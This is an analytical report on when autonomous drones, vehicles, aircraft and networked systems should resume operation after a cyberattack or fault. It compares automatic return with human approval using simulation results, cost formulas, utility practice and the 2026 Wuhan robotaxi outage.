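Most of the evidence comes from simulation. Dash and colleagues ran more than 18,000 missions, each lasting one to five minutes, with a virtual quadcopter and a virtual rover in ten kinds of environment. They counted a recovery as successful only if the vehicle completed its mission and came within 5 metres of its final waypoint. Under open attacks, which immediately cause large errors, SpecGuard succeeded in 92.1 per cent of missions, while the five earlier systems succeeded in between 37.5 and 46 per cent.

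The results below are for stealthy attacks, with 1,200 simulated missions per system. The five earlier systems are software-sensor recovery (SSR), UnRocker, DeLorean, fault-tolerant control (FTC) and PID-Piper. A violation rate of 80 per cent means that four in five of the rule violations the attacker aimed for occurred.

| System | Method of recovery | Violation rate | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
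| SSR | Virtual sensors with the normal controller | 81% | 35% |
| UnRocker | Learned correction of sensor readings with the normal controller | 86% | 17% |
| DeLorean | Rollback for the false sensor with the normal controller | 69.5% | 43% |
| FTC | Learned recovery controller | 90% | 17% |
| PID-Piper | Recovery controller based on a learned model of the vehicle | 70% | 39.75% |
| SpecGuard | Learned recovery controller with rollback | 14.83% | 90.41% |

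The comparison is somewhat unfair to SSR and FTC, whose designers mainly wanted to prevent crashes and did not promise to complete the mission. But both systems also did badly at preventing crashes. Under open attacks, more than 90 per cent of the failed recoveries by SSR, FTC and PID-Piper ended in a collision. When SpecGuard failed, the vehicle missed the final waypoint by more than 5 metres but never collided. Dash and Pattabiraman also helped to develop PID-Piper and DeLorean, so they had no obvious reason to make all the older systems look weak. An independent replication would still be useful.

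Much of SpecGuard's advantage comes from replacing the normal controller during the attack. When the researchers kept the rollback but continued to use the normal controller, only 45.8 per cent of missions succeeded. In one simulated flight the drone crashed, which the researchers attribute to the normal controller's known tendency to overcompensate under attack. Other designs that correct a sensor reading but keep the normal controller could have the same problem.

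The tests on real vehicles were much smaller. Dash and colleagues flew 20 missions with a Tarot 650 drone and drove 20 with an Aion R1 rover, half under open attacks and half under stealthy ones. The drone completed 90 per cent of its missions and the rover all of them, without a crash and with delays of 6 to 7 per cent. These figures agree with the simulations, but 20 missions per vehicle are too few to establish a low failure rate. A rover that fails 13 per cent of its missions would still have about a 6 per cent chance of completing 20 in a row.

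The researchers inserted the false readings through software, at the point where sensor data enter the control system, rather than broadcasting counterfeit signals at the vehicles. They describe this as the usual method because real signal attacks are difficult to stage. The missions are good evidence that SpecGuard can steer a physical machine when a sensor gives false readings, but weaker evidence of how the whole sequence, from counterfeit signal to alarm to switch-back, would work in the field.

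SpecGuard's main results also assume that the attacker falsifies one type of sensor at a time. In 600 further simulated missions with simultaneous attacks on satellite navigation and gyroscopes, the violation rate rose to 24 per cent. Dash and colleagues consider such attacks difficult to carry out against a moving vehicle, but Lu and colleagues see a trend towards attacks on several sensors at once.

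### Recovery planned by a language model

In 2025, Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Zhang's method, proposed having an AI model choose a drone's safe places during the flight, so that mission planners would no longer have to choose them before take-off. The model, a multimodal language model that handles images as well as text, would receive sensor data and a description of the surroundings. It would then supply the numbers that define a safe region, such as the lowest and highest acceptable altitude, and a conventional recovery controller would fly the drone there.

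In their example, a drone under attack has four buildings below it, two crowded and two empty. The language model examines the camera image, ranks possible landing places and gives a reason for each. The researchers expect it to make mistakes, such as choosing a place that is unsafe or that the drone cannot reach, so they plan a separate verifier to check each choice before the recovery controller acts on it. They also want to shrink the model to under 0.2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, so that it can run quickly on a drone. Because attackers might manipulate the model, they propose running it several times on partly masked inputs and combining the answers.

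None of this is yet evidence for automatic return. The proposal's measured results concern the conventional recovery controller, and the researchers left evaluating the language-model part to future work. They still list the release decision as an open problem. *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025), which cites the proposal, applies AI to sudden landing decisions, not to the return to work, and has the model justify each decision in a paragraph.

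Other recent research on recovery relies mostly on simulation. *ARMOR* (2025) trains a drone controller to keep flying safely under sensor attacks, including kinds not used in training, and tests it on one simulated vehicle model. *REPOSE* (2026) examines how much security work a control computer can do without missing too many deadlines. In its simulated example, an attacker corrupts the input two seconds into the run, and the protective operation takes half a second. A restart gives the system a clean internal state, but the output still drifts slightly from the ideal because the attack polluted the computer's cache, its fast short-term memory.

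### Automatic exit from a failed mode on the F-16

Military aircraft have used automatic takeover and hand-back of control for more than a decade. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014, takes control when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet (about 5,200 to 2,400 metres) in under ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. There was no attack, but the incident shows that a working communications link is of little use when the person at the other end cannot respond.

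Hobbs and colleagues list generalised versions of the requirements for Auto GCAS, in order of priority. The first is to do no harm, the second is not to interfere with the pilot, and the third is to prevent collisions. The pilot can interrupt a manoeuvre or turn the system off. The system must end a manoeuvre as soon as it determines that the aircraft will clear the terrain, so nobody has to approve the return to normal flight.

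Three further requirements cover faults in the subsystems that Auto GCAS depends on. Monitors must check these subsystems and report any failure to Auto GCAS. While a subsystem has failed, Auto GCAS must not start an automatic recovery, because with faulty navigation data it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground. Once the failure is gone, Auto GCAS must leave the failed mode.

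This is a working model for automatic return after a fault. The condition for leaving the failed mode is simple, engineers can test it in advance, and no technician has to re-enable the protection in mid-flight. Requiring human approval could leave the pilot unprotected after a fault lasting a few seconds.

The model applies only partly to a cyber incident. The requirements work only if the monitors report failures accurately. An attacker who controlled a monitor could disable the protection by continuously reporting a failure, or let the system act on false data by hiding a real one. The published requirements also set no waiting period after a failure disappears, although the full specification may contain one. This is a weakness because an attacker may only have paused. Auto GCAS also returns control to a pilot, who can judge whether the aircraft is behaving normally, whereas a driverless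 vehicle returns control to software that the attacker may have targeted.

### When the attacker has altered the software

Most of the experiments leave out the case that most worries supporters of human approval, an attack that compromises the recovery software itself. Dash and colleagues exclude attacks on the vehicle's software and communications. They assume that SpecGuard runs in a trusted part of the computer, and they rely on attack detection from earlier work without measuring it again. Zhang and colleagues assume a working detector, an uncompromised recovery controller and motors that respond to its commands.

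These assumptions are sensible when the attacker has only a radio transmitter. They fail if malicious code can alter the release checks, as supporters of human approval fear. In SpecGuard, the code could silence the alarm and so regain control of the drone.

Some designs address altered software, mainly by putting the protective parts out of its reach. *S3A* (2012) uses simplex to guard against malware in the normal controller, and its decision module monitors the computer's state as well as the machine's movement. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of resilience methods, describes a vehicle design called BlueBox, which runs a formally verified recovery controller on separate hardware. If the normal controller issues a command that would flip a drone or take it outside its permitted area, the recovery controller blocks the command and takes over. The review also warns that malicious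 code can hide in a controller's memory indefinitely, so even a week of good behaviour does not show that the controller is clean.

*CyFence* (2025) uses a protected area of the processor to check a controller's output against limits calculated from a mathematical model. In its example, an attacker changes one of the controller's settings, and the output crosses the limit after about 0.4 seconds. A smaller change that kept the output within the limits would not trigger the check. When the check is triggered, the paper recommends activating a second controller, or shutting the machine down if the right action depends on circumstances, as with robots that work alongside people. The altered controller does not go back to work in either case. *CyFence* also describes it as impossible to define one perfect recovery policy in advance for every system.

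In formal work on attacks against motors and other actuators, Oliveira and colleagues call a system recoverable only if it has a protected path to a safe region from every state in which the software might first detect the attack. Designers can check this on a model before the machine enters service, and a failed check would be a reason not to rely on automatic recovery. But this is a mathematical result about modelled systems, and real malware may do things the model leaves out.

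Automatic return is most convincing when the deception comes from outside the computer and the vehicle has independent evidence that the deception has stopped. A drone that has flown out of range of a transmitter sending false signals, and whose sensors agree again, can reasonably resume its survey. If its flight software may have changed, the decision to resume has to come from a person or from hardware that the malicious code could not have reached. SpecGuard's missions did not test a return after possible changes to the software, and a high success rate against false gyroscope readings does not show that such a return would be safe.

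## The case for setting the conditions of return in advance

Automatic return suits a drone that has flown clear of false signals, while human approval suits one whose software may have changed. Supporters of conditional return therefore want a system to allow both, and want the operator to write down before take-off which incidents require approval and which allow automatic return.

When the conditions of return are written in advance, engineers can test them on simulated incidents and find mistakes before a real one occurs. The people writing them are not under pressure from a grounded fleet and impatient customers. The person who later approves the restart also has a standard that was set before the test results came in. The Alignment Forum's critic found such a standard missing when OpenAI ended its internal pause.

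### Authority that depends on the situation

Aviation researchers have studied a similar choice. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, argues that designers should decide "who does what and when", because a pilot who handles a task well at one time may be tired or short of time at another.

Inagaki's main example is an engine alarm during take-off. The pilot should brake if the aircraft is below a certain speed, called V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alarm, work out what has happened, decide and start braking. In Inagaki's mathematical model, the sensor can give false alarms, the pilot can mistake a burst tyre or a bird strike for an engine failure, and wrong or late decisions cause losses. Inagaki compared the expected losses and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot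 should have authority far below V1, and the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, the answer depends on the circumstances. In experiments, Inagaki and two colleagues also found that shifting authority made decisions more accurate than a better display alone did.

These results do not apply directly to restarts, which rarely have to happen within two seconds, but they show that a single measurable quantity can change who should decide. For a circling drone, that quantity might be the remaining battery charge.

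Warships with the Aegis combat system already have a small set of such rules, which determine how the system operates in combat. In one mode the crew controls everything, and in another the system prepares a weapon but an operator must press the fire button. In a third mode the system defends the ship automatically, because an operator might not be able to react in time.

### Van Bossuyt and O'Halloran's method

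Aegis's modes reflect a judgement about reaction time. *A Method to Choose Between Automation and Human Operators for Recovery Actions* (Van Bossuyt and O'Halloran, 2019) presents a procedure that also considers cost and the chance of success. It is meant for the concept phase of a design, when engineers can still change a system's architecture without much effect on cost or schedule. The recovery actions it covers can aim for a safe shutdown, degraded operation or a return to normal, so the method can apply to releases as well as emergency measures. The paper's example is a spent fuel pool, the basin of water in which a nuclear power plant cools used fuel.

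Before the four steps begin, the designers model what the system does and which components perform each function. They also plan sensors to detect failures early. This work produces a list of cut sets (combinations of failures that bring the system down), ranked by probability.

First, the designers identify the worst cyberattacks the system could suffer and narrow them down to the most probable or most worrying. Second, they list recovery actions for these attacks and estimate each action's cost and probability of success twice, once for a human operator and once for an automated system. For the operator, they can use human reliability assessment, a group of techniques for estimating how often people make mistakes at a given task.

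Step three is the trade-off study. The designers calculate the probability of a successful recovery, the cost of the recovery action and the cost of a successful attack. In step four, they turn these into risk numbers using the formula

Rn = cost × probability of occurrence.

The designers calculate one risk number for a successful recovery and another for a failed one, then add the two. They do this for the human operator and for automation so that they can compare the totals.

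The choice between an operator and an automated system can depend on how much the owner would lose if recovery failed. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack stops a cooling pump. An operator's attempt to restart it costs $20,000 and succeeds 95 per cent of the time, while an automated attempt costs $2,000 and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If the attempt fails, the owner also loses $500,000 to the attack. The expected cost is $45,000 with the operator ($20,000 plus 5 per cent of $500,000) and $52,000 with automation ($2,000 plus 10 per cent of $500,000), so the operator is the better choice. If the loss were only $300,000, the expected costs would be $35,000 and $32,000, and automation would be better. The two options have the same expected cost when the loss is $360,000.

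Van Bossuyt and O'Halloran deliberately assign no probabilities to the attacks themselves, because they believe nobody can predict attacks adequately and expect attackers to break tomorrow whatever security exists today. Designers can test a pump or observe operators in a simulator, but whether anyone attacks the pool next year depends on what an adversary decides and which weaknesses come to light. Step one does ask designers to pick the "most probable" attacks, which requires some judgement about likelihood, but the calculation doesn't include a figure for it.

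Leaving out the probability of an attack does no harm when the only question is who should carry out the recovery, because it multiplies the total cost of both options equally and doesn't change which is cheaper. The omission matters when a designer is deciding whether to buy an automated recovery system at all, because the owner pays for the equipment even if no attack comes.

A harder problem is that the probability of a successful recovery also depends on the attacker. An operator who reliably restarts a pump after an ordinary fault may fail if malicious code is falsifying the pressure readings. Van Bossuyt and O'Halloran leave to future work both attacks on the recovery itself and recoveries that combine people and automation. Their case study also gives no uncertainty for its data, although they note that the formulas can account for it. When two totals are as close as $35,000 and $32,000,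 a small error in one estimate could reverse the choice.

### What a wait is worth

The same approach works for the release decision. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) provides a precedent in its criterion for choosing whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The criterion combines how often each misses real failures and raises false alarms, the benefits and losses from right and wrong decisions, and the prior probability of a failure.

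For a system on hold, a simple version is

cost of a release route = c × T + p × m × L.

Here c is the cost of holding the system for one minute, T is the wait in minutes, p is the probability that the system is still compromised, m is the chance that the check misses the compromise, and L is the loss from a wrong release. The formula adds detail to the earlier test for human approval, which compared the harm a reviewer prevents with the harm from waiting.

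These figures are invented. Suppose the probability that a system is compromised, p, is 0.10, and the loss from releasing a compromised system, L, is $1,000,000. An automatic check misses 20 per cent of compromised systems, so the expected loss from wrong releases is 0.10 × 0.20 × $1,000,000, or $20,000. A person misses 5 per cent, so the expected loss is $5,000. Human approval therefore saves $15,000 in expected loss. If each minute on hold costs $50, it is worth waiting up to 300 minutes longer for a person than for the automatic check. If each minute costs $1,000, because the system is blocking a busy road or its battery is running out, the limit is 15 minutes.

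The person's accuracy matters as much as the price of a minute:

| Compromised systems the person misses | Expected loss avoided | Longest worthwhile extra wait at $50 a minute | Longest worthwhile extra wait at $1,000 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $15,000 | 300 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 10% | $10,000 | 200 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 15% | $5,000 | 100 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 20% | $0 | None | None |
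| 30% | −$10,000 | None | None |

At 20 per cent, the person is no better than the software, so waiting for approval gains nothing. Above that, human approval adds risk as well as delay. An attacker can raise the figure by deceiving the approver. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) describes an earlier attack in which the intruders took over the control-room displays and imitated normal operation so that the operators would see no need to intervene.

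The formula so far leaves out the cost of repairing clean systems that wrongly fail the check. Let f be the chance that a clean system fails and R the cost of the needless repair, including the extra time out of service. The additional cost is (1 − p) × f × R. Suppose the automatic check wrongly fails 5 per cent of clean systems, and a more suspicious person fails 15 per cent. If a repair costs $10,000, the person causes $900 more in needless repairs on average, and the saving from human approval falls from $15,000 to $14,100. For a ship that has to go into dry dock at a cost of $200,000, the extra repairs cost $18,000 on average, which is more than the whole saving. The calculation excludes repairs to compromised systems because the owner has to pay for those sooner or later.

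Designers can turn the formula into rules by applying it to each type of incident. Two incidents on the survey drone illustrate this, again with invented figures and the same L. In the first, the drone received counterfeit navigation signals, but it has left the area and its sensors agree. Suppose p is only 0.01, and the software misses 10 per cent of compromises while a person misses 5 per cent. Human approval then saves $500, which justifies a ten-minute wait if waiting costs $50 a minute. Few operators could arrange a proper review that quickly, so the drone should release itself. In the second incident, something has altered the flight software. If p is 0.50, and the software misses 60 per cent of compromises while a person misses 10 per cent, human approval saves $250,000. Even at $1,000 a minute, it would be worth waiting more than four hours for approval.

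Real operators will not know these numbers precisely, and an attacker can change some of them. The calculation is still useful when one option is clearly better, as in these two cases, where the estimates could be wrong by a factor of five without changing either rule. In closer cases, designers have to decide which error they would rather make.

### Acting when a belief crosses a threshold

A rule written before take-off has to work with a value of p that changes during the incident. Research on computer networks offers a way to keep that value up to date. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) describes TOLERANCE, a system for a web service that runs as several copies on separate machines. The service stays correct as long as no more than a certain number of copies are compromised or crashed at once. A controller on each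 machine decides when to wipe its copy and start a fresh one.

The controller cannot see directly whether its copy is compromised. It counts security alerts, weighted by priority, and uses them to update its belief, the probability of a compromise given all the alerts and actions so far. Suppose the belief is 10 per cent and the latest minute's alerts are five times as likely on a compromised copy as on a healthy one. The odds of a compromise rise from 1:9 to 5:9, and the belief becomes 36 per cent. After another minute like that, it is 74 per cent. The full calculation also allows for the chance that the copy was compromised or cleaned by a software update in the meantime.

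Wiping a copy counts as a loss of one unit, and leaving a compromised copy running counts as a loss of η units per time step. If only the present step mattered, the controller should wipe a copy when its estimate of the probability that the copy is compromised exceeds 1/η, which is 50 per cent if η is 2. Wiping the copy now usually also prevents later losses, which lowers the threshold. Hammar and Stadler prove that, under certain assumptions, the best strategy is to wait until the estimate reaches a threshold and then wipe the copy. One assumption is that high-priority alerts become more likely during an intrusion, which they consider true of many types of attack but not all. If the system also wipes every copy on a fixed schedule, the threshold rises as the next scheduled wipe approaches, because wiping a copy early then prevents less loss.

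The researchers tested the design on a cluster of 13 servers against ten types of intrusion, including password guessing and attacks on known software flaws. They compared it with a system that never recovers, one that wipes copies on a schedule, and one that wipes copies on a schedule and also adds machines when alerts surge. The figures below are for a service that started with three copies, and the last two comparison systems wiped copies every 25 minutes.

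| Strategy | Time the service was available | Average time from compromise to the start of recovery | Share of time steps with a recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief threshold (TOLERANCE) | 99% | 1.4 minutes | 9% |
| Schedule only | 93% | 8.6 minutes | 4% |
| Schedule plus extra machines | 94% | 6.6 minutes | 3% |
| No recovery | 8% | No recovery | 0% |

The threshold strategy reacted much sooner than the schedule, but it wiped copies more than twice as often. With nine copies and a scheduled wipe every 15 minutes, every system that recovered was available at least 99 per cent of the time. The threshold strategy's advantage in availability almost disappeared in that setup, but it was still faster, at 1.4 minutes against 4.4 or more.

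In *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, Hammar and Stadler (2025) treat intrusion prevention as a series of decisions about when to act, and they also find that the best strategies have thresholds. Their software learns the thresholds in a simulator, and they then test the resulting strategies on a digital twin, a working replica of a real computer network.

These results concern the start of a recovery. Release is easy in Hammar and Stadler's web service because the controller never has to determine whether a repaired copy is clean. It discards the suspect copy, starts a new one that may run different software, and loads the new copy's data from several other copies that agree. The nearest equivalent for the survey drone would be to send up a different drone. An operator with only one drone must decide when it is fit to return to service.

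The estimated probability of compromise can also guide the decision to release the drone. The drone might release itself when the probability falls below 1 per cent, call a person when it is between 1 and 30 per cent, and go to the workshop when it is higher. The lower limit would be set by weighing the harm of a wrong release against that of a needless hold, as in the 99-to-1 calculation. It should also be well below the level that triggers a hold, as with the switch back in simplex designs.

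Hammar and Stadler acknowledge that their method's performance depends on the accuracy of the detection model, and that an attacker could trigger unnecessary recoveries with a flood of false alerts. They assume that the controller runs in a protected part of the machine. For a release rule, suppressed alerts are a greater danger than false ones, because malicious code that suppresses alerts would lower the controller's belief that the drone is compromised until the drone released itself.

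### Returning in stages

An operator can return a system to work in stages. In each stage the system could do a little more harm than in the last, and each provides evidence for deciding whether to start the next. For a fleet of survey drones after a suspected software attack, the stages could be as follows.

1. One drone starts with restricted functions. It accepts commands from a single ground station, takes no software updates and carries no customer data.
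2. It flies slowly over an empty field, close to the ground. Halving its speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter, and a crash there would destroy little apart from the drone.
3. It resumes ordinary survey work alone while the rest of the fleet stays on the ground. If all the drones run the same software, a fault that survived the clean-up then affects one of them instead of twenty.
4. The other drones follow in small groups, and the whole fleet goes through a watch period with more sensitive alarms.
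5. The operator lifts the remaining restrictions. At any earlier stage, an unexplained irregularity sends the drones back to the hold.

Staging can also divide the decision between software and people. Suppose a slow drone over an empty field can cause at most $20,000 of damage. With the earlier values for p and m, human approval of that stage saves only $300 in expected loss, which justifies waiting at most six minutes at $50 a minute, so the software may as well start the test flight without approval. Full operation, where L is $1,000,000, still justifies waiting up to 300 minutes for human approval, and the approver will also have the results of the test flight.

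The restrictions have to hold even if the drone is compromised, so a recovery controller on separate hardware should enforce them, as in the BlueBox design.

A watch period without alarms is evidence only against malicious code that would probably have triggered one in that time. Suppose the probability p that a drone is compromised starts at 10 per cent, and a compromised drone has a 20 per cent chance of triggering an alarm each hour. Ten hours without an alarm then reduce p to about 1.2 per cent. If the attacker has programmed the code to wait for a month, those ten hours don't change p. A test flight over a field doesn't change it either if the code becomes active only near a particular target. Operators can improve the test by flying the drone over its usual routes and changing its clock, but they can't try every condition that an attacker might have chosen.

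### A limit on automatic attempts

Electricity companies have long restored power automatically up to a fixed point, after which a person must take over. Most faults on overhead power lines are brief, such as those caused by nearby lightning. A device called a recloser cuts the power, waits, and switches it back on. If the fault has gone, customers notice only a short interruption.

In Schneider Electric's *Automatic Reclose Sequence*, the owner can set the recloser to lock out after one to four trips. With a setting of four, it restores power up to three times. If the fault is still there after the third, it trips again and stays open until a person closes it, on site or remotely.

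Repeated failure is a reason to stop restarting a system. Suppose 10 per cent of the incidents on a drone have a lasting cause that a restart never removes, and each restart has an 80 per cent chance of clearing any other incident. The probability of a lasting cause is then 36 per cent after one failed restart, 74 per cent after two and 93 per cent after three. A fourth attempt would probably fail and give an attacker another look at how the drone recovers.

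With only a limit per incident, an attacker could cause many short incidents and let the drone recover from each. Some reclosing equipment also limits the total over time. On one ABB relay, the owner can set a maximum number of reclosures within a period of up to 250 minutes. A drone could likewise have three attempts per incident and, say, five per day. The count must survive a reboot, and the flight software must not be able to change it, or malicious code could reset it.

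The limit also lets an attacker force a lockout by triggering harmless alarms until the drone has used up its attempts. That lockout would be needless, but for the survey drone it is usually less harmful than an unsafe restart.

Operators can change the limit when the consequences change. In California, where a live power line that touches dry vegetation can start a wildfire, the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) limits where and when lines may reclose automatically. Its *Fire Index Patrol and Non-Reclose Procedure* (2021) covers how staff disable automatic reclosing in areas of high fire risk and when a crew must patrol the line. Under its *Enhanced Power Line Safety Settings (EPSS) and Patrol Process* (2022), a committee approves the criteria in advance. When conditions meet them, operators switch off the reclosing relay on the listed devices and make the protection more sensitive.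 According to PG&E's *Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings* (2025), crews patrol the line after a shutdown and repair any damage before they restore power.

This is conditional return in routine use, though for faults rather than attacks. The same branch on the same line leads to an automatic restart in some conditions and a human inspection in others, because wrongly restoring power does much more harm when the ground is dry. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) notes that PG&E reports significantly fewer ignitions with the new, stricter settings, but that customers have more frequent and longer unplanned outages, some lasting days. The ignition figures come from the company and reflect the more sensitive shut-off as well as the loss of automatic reclosing, so they do not show how many fires the human patrols prevented.

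### When the system chooses the wrong rule

Conditional return depends on a correct diagnosis, because the diagnosis determines which rule applies. Unlike a recloser on a power line, an autonomous system under attack may face an opponent who wants it to misjudge the fault. If the survey drone may restart by itself after counterfeit signals but needs a person's approval after a change to its software, an attacker who has changed the software will try to make the incident look like counterfeit signals.

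Such mistakes can be expensive. In the invented example with altered software, the expected loss was $300,000 with automatic release and $50,000 with human approval. If the drone mistakes one in ten of these incidents for a harmless one, the average loss from wrong releases rises from $50,000 to $75,000 per incident. The Cruise car made this type of mistake without an attacker when it applied its rule for side impacts to a different kind of collision.

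Designers can reduce the danger by requiring positive evidence for automatic return. The drone should have an attestation that its software is unchanged, rather than merely having found no sign of alteration, along with an independent position fix and a record showing that the false readings stopped when it left the area. Any incident that does not fit a listed description goes to a human approver. This makes the scheme safer but less useful, because real incidents are often ambiguous and many will need approval.

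People can also misunderstand which rule is in force. Inagaki describes how an operator may think one condition applies when the automation has detected a slightly different one, and then be surprised by what the machine does. A technician who believes a drone is waiting for approval may walk up to it just as it releases itself. Such surprises become more likely as the rules contain more conditions. A short list of rules, and a display showing which one the drone is applying and what it will do next, would make them rarer.

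### When nobody answers

Every rule that sends an incident to a person also needs to cover what happens if nobody responds. One option is a time-out, where the system asks for approval, waits for a fixed period and then returns to operation if nobody has objected. This is level 6 on the ten-level scale of automation that Inagaki uses, where a person has a limited time to veto an action. At level 5, the computer acts only after a person approves.

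Time-outs are attractive because they limit the delay. In a simulation of an emergency procedure for a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator, Inagaki and two colleagues found that level 6 had the shortest expected completion time of the three levels they compared. Level 7, where the computer acts and then informs people, put the least mental load on the operators.

In a cyber incident, however, the attacker may be the reason the operator is silent. Someone who has compromised the drone can jam its radio link, or flood the operator with other alarms, and wait for the time-out to expire. The drone then returns to work based only on its own checks, even though its designers had decided that this type of incident needed human approval. With the original figures and a 30-minute time-out at $50 a minute, the owner bears $1,500 for the wait plus $20,000 in expected loss. The total is $21,500,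 compared with $20,000 for immediate automatic release. The true figure is probably higher, because the operator's silence raises p.

What the system does after the time-out matters more than how long it waits. Inagaki also places the F-16's ground-collision system at level 6, since it takes control if the pilot does not respond to a warning. The lack of response suggests that the pilot is unconscious, and the automatic action moves the aircraft away from danger. Releasing a suspect drone after a time-out moves it towards danger instead. A drone that gets no answer could therefore reasonably fly to a prepared landing site and switch off its motors, but it should not resume its survey.

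The designers can also distinguish an operator who has seen the request and not objected from one who never received it. The drone could start the countdown only after receiving a cryptographically signed acknowledgement, and stop the countdown whenever the link fails. A second approver on a different network would make it harder for an attacker to block both approvers at once. Neither measure helps if the attacker controls the approver's computer and can send the acknowledgement from there.

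If the drone stays on hold until somebody answers, an attacker gains nothing by waiting. Jamming could keep it on hold needlessly, but that risk is acceptable when the drone is parked in a field. If it is circling with 12 minutes of battery left, the rules also have to include a place to land.

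## When holding position is safe and when it is not

A parked car can wait days for someone to approve its restart, but a drone in the air has to come down when its battery runs out. Requiring human approval is only as safe as holding position until it comes, so the argument for waiting is much stronger for some machines than for others.

### What a hold requires on different machines

The table gives rough values, and individual models differ widely.

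| Hold | Energy used | Sensors and links still needed | How long it can last | Whom it endangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stopped in a traffic lane | Little, for computers, lights and heating | Brakes and warning lights, plus a link to call for help | Many hours on the battery, but dangerous at once on a fast road | Passengers, following traffic, anyone waiting for an ambulance behind it |
| Car parked off the road | Very little | None to stay still | Days or weeks | Almost nobody |
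| Multirotor drone hovering | About as much as slow flight | Tilt, height and position sensors | Often 15 to 40 minutes from a full battery | People below |
| Fixed-wing aircraft circling | Similar to slow cruising | Tilt, airspeed and height sensors, plus position to stay over one place | Under an hour to more than a day | People below and other aircraft |
| Ship keeping station with thrusters | Fuel, continuously | Position, heading and wind sensors | Days or weeks | Nearby vessels, and divers working from the ship |
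| Spacecraft in safe mode | Little, usually from solar panels | Sun or star sensors, plus a radio link to the ground | Weeks or longer if power and temperature stay stable | Mainly the mission |

Holding position is safest when it needs no working software. Brakes keep a parked car still, and an anchor can hold a ship in shallow water. A multirotor drone stays in the air only while its flight controller reads the sensors and corrects the motors many times a second. If malicious code has altered that controller, hovering depends on software the operator no longer trusts, unless a separate recovery controller takes over.

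A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, and the speed below which it stalls rises by about 7 per cent when it turns in a 30-degree bank. An attacker who falsifies the airspeed reading could therefore bring down an aircraft that is only circling.

Whether holding position is safe also depends on where the system is. A ship that stops its engines in open water may drift for hours without hitting anything. In a channel with a current of 1 metre per second and shallows 600 metres downstream, it could run aground in ten minutes. An electric car with 45 kilowatt-hours left, using 1.5 kilowatts while stopped, could power its computers and lights for 30 hours, but on a motorway another vehicle might hit it in the first minute.

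A drone can hover while it waits for approval only as long as its battery allows. Suppose the survey drone is a multirotor with enough charge for 12 more minutes in the air. The nearest prepared landing site is 3 minutes away, landing takes 1 minute, and the operator wants 3 minutes in reserve. The drone can hover for 5 minutes before it has to leave for the site, or 2 minutes if a headwind doubles the flight time. An approver who needs 10 minutes to examine the evidence would be too late in either case.

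If the drone lands immediately, the approver can take hours or days to decide. The hold then has a short stage in the air and a long one on the ground, and human approval suits the ground stage much better. Landing has drawbacks, because a technician may have to fetch the drone, and a drone with false position readings may miss the site. But an operator who waits for the battery to run low can no longer choose where it lands.

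### The Wuhan outage of March 2026

A driverless car's standard emergency response is to stop, but many cars stopping at once can block roads, as an outage in the Chinese city of Wuhan showed. Police began receiving reports of driverless taxis blocking roads at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The taxis belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu. A traffic police officer put the number of cars involved at 100 or more, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, according to Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*.

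The Next Web (2026) describes cars stopped on elevated highways and in the middle lanes of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step into traffic and called the police.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. His 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded, which suggests that it could still drive and had not needed to stay in traffic.

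A support centre that can handle one stopped car may fail when a hundred stop together. In Wuhan, some passengers reached help much more easily than others. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that one passenger waited ten minutes for staff who, according to the car's screen, would come within five, then pressed the emergency button and reached an agent within seconds. Another passenger's emergency calls were repeatedly cut off, and it took more than 20 attempts to reach the customer service line, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技.

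Reports conflict on whether there were collisions. Police said that nobody was injured, and Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026), a news agency report, says there were no accidents either. But Wang mentions online videos in which other vehicles had run into the back of some taxis. Collisions without injuries would be consistent with the police statement, so some probably happened, but there is no official count.

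In their preliminary findings, police attributed the outage to a "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing. No official source has called it an attack. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang's news organisation that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central computers than had a driving software failure. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published in July, presents this explanation as fact and adds that the lost connection triggered the cars' minimal-risk response, which stopped them where they were. That account fits the message Lu heard, but it is not an official finding.

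In April, Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the results of its investigation. *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause by late July, and FintecDaily reported in early September that Baidu still had not. The preliminary police statement is therefore the latest official finding reported.

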